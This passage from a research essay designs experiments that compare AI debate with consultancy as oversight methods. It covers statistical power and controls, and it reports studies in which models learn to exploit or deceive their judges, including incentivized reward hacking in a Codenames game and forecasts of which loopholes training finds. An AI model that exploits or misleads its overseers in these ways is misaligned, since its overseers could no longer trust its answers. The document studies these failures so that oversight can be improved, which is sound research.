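Low statistical power limits more than the evidence on obfuscated arguments. Many debate experiments were small or changed several things at once, so two or three explanations fit almost every result. But the explanations predict different results for experiments that change one thing at a time.

### Rival predictions

| Explanation | What should happen as pressure rises | Control that should remove the effect |
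|---|---|---|
| Truth advantage: true answers are easier to defend | Judge accuracy rises in debate and consultancy | Stop the judge from verifying the evidence |
| Two-sided information: the judge can compare two cases | Judge accuracy is higher with two cases than with one at every level, even before optimisation | Show the consultancy judge a separate case for the other answer |
| Restraint: an opponent makes tricks unprofitable | The protocols start close together, then answer accuracy falls in consultancy and holds in debate | Stop consultancy training at its most accurate point |
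| Untrained judge: debate only makes up for inexperience | Debate pulls ahead with a frozen judge but not with a trained one | Train the judge on each protocol |
| Arithmetic of acceptance rates | Judge accuracy in consultancy falls as the win rate climbs above 50%, but the area under the ROC curve doesn't | Reset the judge's threshold at each level so that it accepts half the consultants |
| Obfuscation | Accuracy in debate rises, then falls at the highest levels | Tell the honest debater where the flaw is |

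More than one of these explanations may be true. Two-sided information and restraint (the opponent deterring tricks) both predict that judges will be more accurate in debate than in consultancy after long training. Their predictions differ at the start of training, when the models have learned few tricks. Debate should already be ahead then if judges benefit from hearing both sides, but it should have little advantage if the opponent mainly deters tricks.

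The restraint explanation also overlaps with the untrained-judge explanation, since a judge that has learned to recognise a trick doesn't need an opponent to expose it. An experimenter could separate them by freezing a trained judge and continuing to optimise the debaters and consultants. If the judge's inexperience was the only problem, its accuracy in consultancy should stay steady. If strongly optimised models eventually exploit any fixed judge, accuracy should fall again in consultancy and fall less in debate.

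### A crossed experiment

One experiment could test most of these predictions together. It would use questions with two candidate answers, half about a hidden text and half about problems the judge can see in full. It would compare four formats.

| Format | What the judge reads | What the models were rewarded for in training |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | A case for one answer | Convincing a judge who reads one case |
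| Double consultancy | A case for each answer, written separately | Convincing a judge who reads one case |
| Debate without rebuttal | A case for each answer, written separately | Being preferred by a judge who reads both cases |
| Full debate | A case for each answer, then replies | Being preferred by a judge who reads both cases and the replies |

Double consultancy and debate without rebuttal look the same to the judge, so any difference between them must come from training. Debate without rebuttal therefore also serves as a condition that most comparisons lack, in which models are trained on double consultancy.

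The experimenters would test each of the four formats at five or more levels of pressure, with both a frozen judge and a trained one. This gives at least 40 conditions, but each type of judge needs only three kinds of training run, because the levels are checkpoints from the same run and the same consultants can serve in single and double consultancy. Five levels are a sensible minimum because accuracy may rise and then fall, and a test of only two levels could miss this if they were on either side of the peak and gave the same accuracy.

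Measuring both judge accuracy and answer accuracy requires two kinds of session, in training and in testing. In half the sessions, the experimenters assign the sides, which keeps judge accuracy independent of how often the models are right. In the other half, a model chooses which answer to defend, and the second speaker, if there is one, defends the other. The share of right choices is the model's answer accuracy. The judge should give probabilities so that the experimenters can calculate the area under the ROC curve. The experimenters should also count false acceptances and false rejections separately, as Elasky and colleagues did.

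The frozen judge needs calibrating first, so that it doesn't accept every consultant's answer. The trained judge would learn from a separate set of questions with known answers, with an update after every batch. The experimenters should also test the trained judge against models one level stronger than any it trained with, because it may resist only the tricks that appeared in its training.

An experiment could test for obfuscation by allowing arguments too long for the judge to check on some questions, and planting a flaw in the argument for the wrong answer. If the judge sides with the wrong answer because nobody found the flaw, telling the honest debater where it is should restore accuracy. If the judge still gets the answer wrong, the cause is probably the judge's own weakness.

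### Matching pressure and resources

Equal numbers of training steps don't mean equal pressure, especially when debate runs use a lower learning rate. Experimenters could instead save checkpoints when a model reaches set levels of KL divergence from its starting point, measured separately for each role. Levels of 0, 2, 5, 10 and 20 nats would cover the range in which Wang's small models began to seriously exploit their judges.

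Some changes add KL without affecting the reward, so the results should also be reported on a scale based on reward gained. A suitable measure is how often the judge supports the optimised model more than the starting model when both argue the same side of the same question. In debate, both would argue against the starting model. This measure starts at 50% under every protocol, and is better than the raw win rate, which stays near 50% in self-play. A conclusion that holds on both the KL and reward scales is much safer than one that holds on only one of them.

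A consultancy run with the same learning rate as debate is still worth including. Matching KL equalises how far each model has moved from its starting point, but not how it was trained, and slower training may by itself produce a better model.

The judge should read the same amount of text in every format. With a limit of 600 words, for example, a single consultant could write 600, each consultant in double consultancy 300, and each speaker in a full debate two speeches of 150. Consultants would practise with both limits. Each protocol should also get the same number of sampled speeches and verdicts in training. Kenton and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they compared pairs of solutions, using seven votes instead of eight to match the total number of judgements in their baseline.

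### Separating training from judging

An opponent might help by improving what a model learns or what the judge sees. Experimenters could find out which by testing models outside the protocol they trained under. If only what the judge sees matters, models trained as consultants should do as well in a debate as models trained as debaters. If training matters, debate-trained models should give better answers than consultancy-trained models even when they speak alone.

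Experiments also need to separate two possible effects of rebuttals. Hiding the later speeches from the judge, as Elasky and colleagues did, measures how much replies change the judge's verdict. Testing whether the prospect of a reply makes the opening speech more honest requires separate training runs with and without replies.

Every final test should include a judge that no model was optimised against, preferably from another model family. If accuracy falls only with the training judge, the models have learned that judge's particular weaknesses. If it falls with both judges, the models have probably become better at defending wrong answers in general.

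### Checking that deception pays

Adding an opponent can't reduce exploitation if honesty is already the best way to win a consultancy. The paper on the 2026 image experiment recommends checking this before comparing protocols. One way is to sample many speeches for each answer and see how often the most convincing case for the wrong answer beats the most convincing case for the right one. If that happens on very few questions, the judge is too strong or the questions are too easy.

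Another check is to reward the model for deception. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* does this with a simplified version of the party game Codenames, in which a model gives a clue that should point to good words and away from bad ones. A flawed overseer ignores two of the four bad words, while a reference overseer checks all four. The adversarial incentive encourages clues that the flawed overseer rates highly and the reference overseer rates poorly, but leaves the reward unchanged when the two agree.

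With ordinary training, the flawed overseer gave the clues an average score of 4.22 when their true score was 2.78. With the incentive, the overseer's average score fell only to 4.00, while the true score fell to 1.73. The overseer's weakness was therefore much larger than ordinary training had revealed. When a critic named the bad words that the overseer would have missed, the incentive lowered the true score only from 2.95 to 2.87.

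In the crossed experiment, the known answers would serve as the reference only in these extra runs. If consultants can't mislead the judge even when rewarded for it, comparing them with debaters would reveal little about whether debate restrains attempts to mislead. If debaters given the same reward also fail, that would be stronger evidence for debate than a run in which nobody tried to mislead the judge.

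### How many judgements it would take

Suppose the experimenters want to detect a rise in judge accuracy from 75% to 79%, which is about the size of the gain that Arnesen and colleagues reported from debate training. They accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. The number of independent judgements needed at each level is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

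or about 1,730 when *p*₁ is 0.75 and *p*₂ is 0.79.

That would show only that accuracy rose under one protocol. Most of the explanations are about whether pressure affects debate and consultancy differently, so the experiment needs to estimate the change in debate minus the change in consultancy. This estimate combines four accuracies instead of two, which roughly doubles the variance. Detecting a 4-point difference between the changes takes about 3,460 judgements in each of four cells, or 13,840 in all. If accuracy rose 4 points in debate and 2 in consultancy, detecting the 2-point difference would take about 14,000 judgements per cell.

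The statistician Andrew Gelman gives a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). By this rule, estimating the difference between pressure's effects in debate and consultancy would take about 16 times the sample needed to estimate its average effect across both. The difference has twice the standard error of the average effect, which quadruples the sample needed, and it is often about half as large, which quadruples it again.

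Researchers often skip this test and conclude that two effects differ because one is statistically significant and the other isn't, which the statistics blog Data Colada describes as a common mistake. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes debate as the only protocol in the training experiment with a significant positive trend. That result alone doesn't show that the trend in debate differs from the trend in consultancy.

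**Shared questions.** The figures above assume that every judgement is independent, but judgements of the same question tend to be right or wrong together. If each question gets *m* judgements with a correlation of *ρ* between them, the sample is worth

number of judgements / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent judgements. With 433 questions, the number Arnesen and colleagues used, eight judgements of each would give 3,464. At a correlation of 0.3, these are worth only about 1,120. More judgements of the same questions could never raise the total above 433/0.3, or about 1,440. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) explains why by splitting the variance into two parts. Repeated sampling averages out the randomness in a model's outputs, but not the variation between questions.

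Using the same questions in every cell recovers some of the lost precision, because a hard question lowers accuracy in all of them. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for paired comparisons, including ones with clustered questions. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, the variance of a paired difference is usually about the same as that of one model's score, which is half the variance of a difference between two independent samples. If pairing helped as much here, 1,730 questions judged once in each cell would be enough. QuALITY has roughly 3,400 HARD questions, but training would need some of them.

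*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. It guards against false differences with a null test, which compares two samples from the same model. If the analysis finds a difference in more than 5% of these comparisons, its error bars are too narrow.

With 40 cells, some differences will look significant by chance. The experimenters should choose a few comparisons in advance and use a correction such as Holm's, which *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies across all comparisons. With five planned tests, the smallest *p*-value must be below 1%, instead of 5%, to count as significant. This stricter threshold raises the number of judgements needed per cell by about half, from 3,460 to 5,160.

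Some explanations predict that accuracy will stay the same, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that it did. The experimenters would have to set a margin in advance and show that the change lies within it. For a margin of 4 percentage points in either direction, this takes about 1,900 independent judgements at each level of optimisation pressure.

Experimenters would have to repeat the training to learn whether a result recurs, because no number of judgements of the same trained models can show this. Suppose the change in accuracy varies between otherwise identical runs with a standard deviation of 2 points. Even with unlimited judgements, detecting a 4-point difference between protocols would take at least four runs per protocol. Each cell would need about 16,100 independent judgements with five runs per protocol, but about 6,800 with eight. When runs are few, adding runs therefore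 helps more than adding judgements.

Eight runs for each combination of the three kinds of training and two kinds of judge would make 48 runs. One group's debate run, with a 30-billion-parameter model and 100 steps, cost about $250 in 2026. At that price, 48 runs would cost about $12,000, though longer training and larger models could easily raise the cost tenfold or more.

### Cheaper approximations

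Best-of-N selection avoids training, but it isn't always cheaper. At the $500 per question that Arcadia Alignment spent, 1,730 questions would cost $865,000, mostly for rebuttals. Without rebuttals, ten answers with ten critiques each would take only 110 outputs and cost about $1 per question, but a pool that small allows only mild selection.

Arcadia Alignment's method for estimating uncertainty is worth copying in experiments of any size. It resampled the questions, then the answers to each question, then the critiques of each answer, and used the same samples for optimised and unoptimised critics. This accounts for both the small number of questions and the random variation in answers and critiques within each question.

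Its set-up also had limitations that wouldn't apply in training. To save money, it gave the debaters no private reasoning, so critics announced flaws before working out whether they were real, and the judge could already be suspicious by the time a critic found a real one. The judge had to answer in a single word because the method needs finely graded scores, and if the judge reasoned and voted five times instead, many answers would get the same score.

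Arcadia Alignment considers success under best-of-N necessary but not sufficient for success in training. Such success may not even be necessary, because selection and training can each find weaknesses that the other misses. In the Codenames experiment, a best-of-8 search with the adversarial incentive reduced the true score under the negligent overseer to 1.12, compared with 1.73 for the trained model. Unlike ordinary best-of-N, this search drew random clues instead of a language model's outputs, and it may have exploited noise in the program that guessed the words.

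Optimising prompts is closer to training in one respect, because an evolved instruction applies to every question and so can capture a general trick. The experimenter can also read what the trick is. But a prompt can only draw out behaviour the model is already capable of, and optimising prompts has no direct equivalent of a long training run. When measuring win rates, Reedi and colleagues also had both debaters argue each side, a precaution that experiments with any of these methods can include.

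### Forecasting which errors training will find

Researchers could use even less compute by predicting, before training begins, how a model will exploit its judge. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) argues that training can reinforce a trick only if the model sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. The paper defines a trick's *exposure* as the rate at which the model produces it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of responses per training step gives the expected number of times the trick will be rewarded at each step.

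For example, with 256 responses per step, a trick that makes up 3% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time earns about 4.6 rewards per step. A trick that makes up 0.3% of responses and fools the judge 90% of the time earns about 0.7. The method predicts that training will find the more common trick first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, seven judges and 14 known tricks, each a kind of empty answer. Exploitation appeared in 12 of their 36 main runs. The trick with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one the judge accepted most often came first in only six. They also recorded predictions before ten further runs. The predictions were right in three of the four runs with one trick blocked and in all six runs with only two tricks available.

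The method has important limits. The model almost never produced these tricks naturally, so Lyu and colleagues planted them in its earlier training data. A forecast can cover only tricks somebody has thought of, and it applies only to the first one the model exploits. In several runs, the model later switched to another trick that the judge accepted more readily.

Forecasting could still quickly test the restraint explanation. The experimenter would measure how often the judge accepts each trick, and how often it accepts honest answers, with and without an opponent's reply. If the reply reduces acceptance of tricks no more than it reduces acceptance of honest answers, there is little reason to expect debate training to favour honesty.

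The same experiments reveal a complication for full training. Many reinforcement learning methods divide each reward by the spread of rewards within a group of attempts. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share *q*, each accepted response then counts for

√[7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*].

This is about 0.7 when the judge accepts 65% of responses and about 1.9 when it accepts 20%. A harsh critic lowers the acceptance rate, so training more strongly reinforces any trick that still works. In Lyu and colleagues' main runs, exploitation appeared only on hard problems, where acceptance was low. The crossed experiment therefore needs some hard questions and a training method that doesn't reward rare successes more heavily under one protocol than another.

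These approximations are most useful for choosing judges, questions and word limits. Testing restraint and obfuscation properly requires full training, because both concern what models learn over many steps.

### Tasks without checkable answers

Elasky and colleagues began with code and logic puzzles because they couldn't have told whether the judge's labels were right on tasks such as research proposals. A later experiment could move towards such tasks in stages.

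An experiment could plant serious errors in otherwise sound work, for example by removing the control group from a research plan, and measure how often the judge accepts them. It can't measure false rejections well, because the rest of the plan may contain flaws that nobody planted.

Another option is *sandwiching*, in which a weaker judge oversees the model and a stronger one, such as a panel of experts, checks the outcome. The experts must assess the work without reading the debate, or the debaters may persuade them too. Expert mistakes also make differences harder to detect. If 10% of expert labels are wrong at random, a true difference of 4 points appears as 3.2, and each cell needs about 6,200 judgements instead of 3,460. Systematic mistakes are worse, since a model may learn to produce the kind of work that experts overrate.

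### Human judges

People can't supply rewards throughout a long training run, but they can judge outputs from its checkpoints. The models would have trained against a different judge, so they would not have been optimised against the human judges. The main question could be covered with four conditions, testing debate and consultancy each before optimisation and at the highest level of optimisation.

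Collecting 13,840 judgements would still take nearly 1,600 people if each judged 8.8 debates, the average in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. This estimate doesn't account for correlation between judgements by the same person. Detecting a 10-point difference would take only about 560 judgements per cell, so human studies are better suited to confirming a large effect found with AI judges than to searching for a small one.

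Asking judges for a verdict before and after each session helps, because groups often start with different accuracy. Carro and colleagues compared these verdicts using McNemar's test, which compares how many changed from wrong to right with how many changed from right to wrong, and ignores those that stayed the same. They also treated judgements of the same debate as a cluster.

A human study could also train some of its judges by telling half the participants the correct answer after each session. If debate's advantage shrank only in that half, that would support the untrained-judge explanation. Participants would need enough sessions to learn from the feedback, probably many more than nine.
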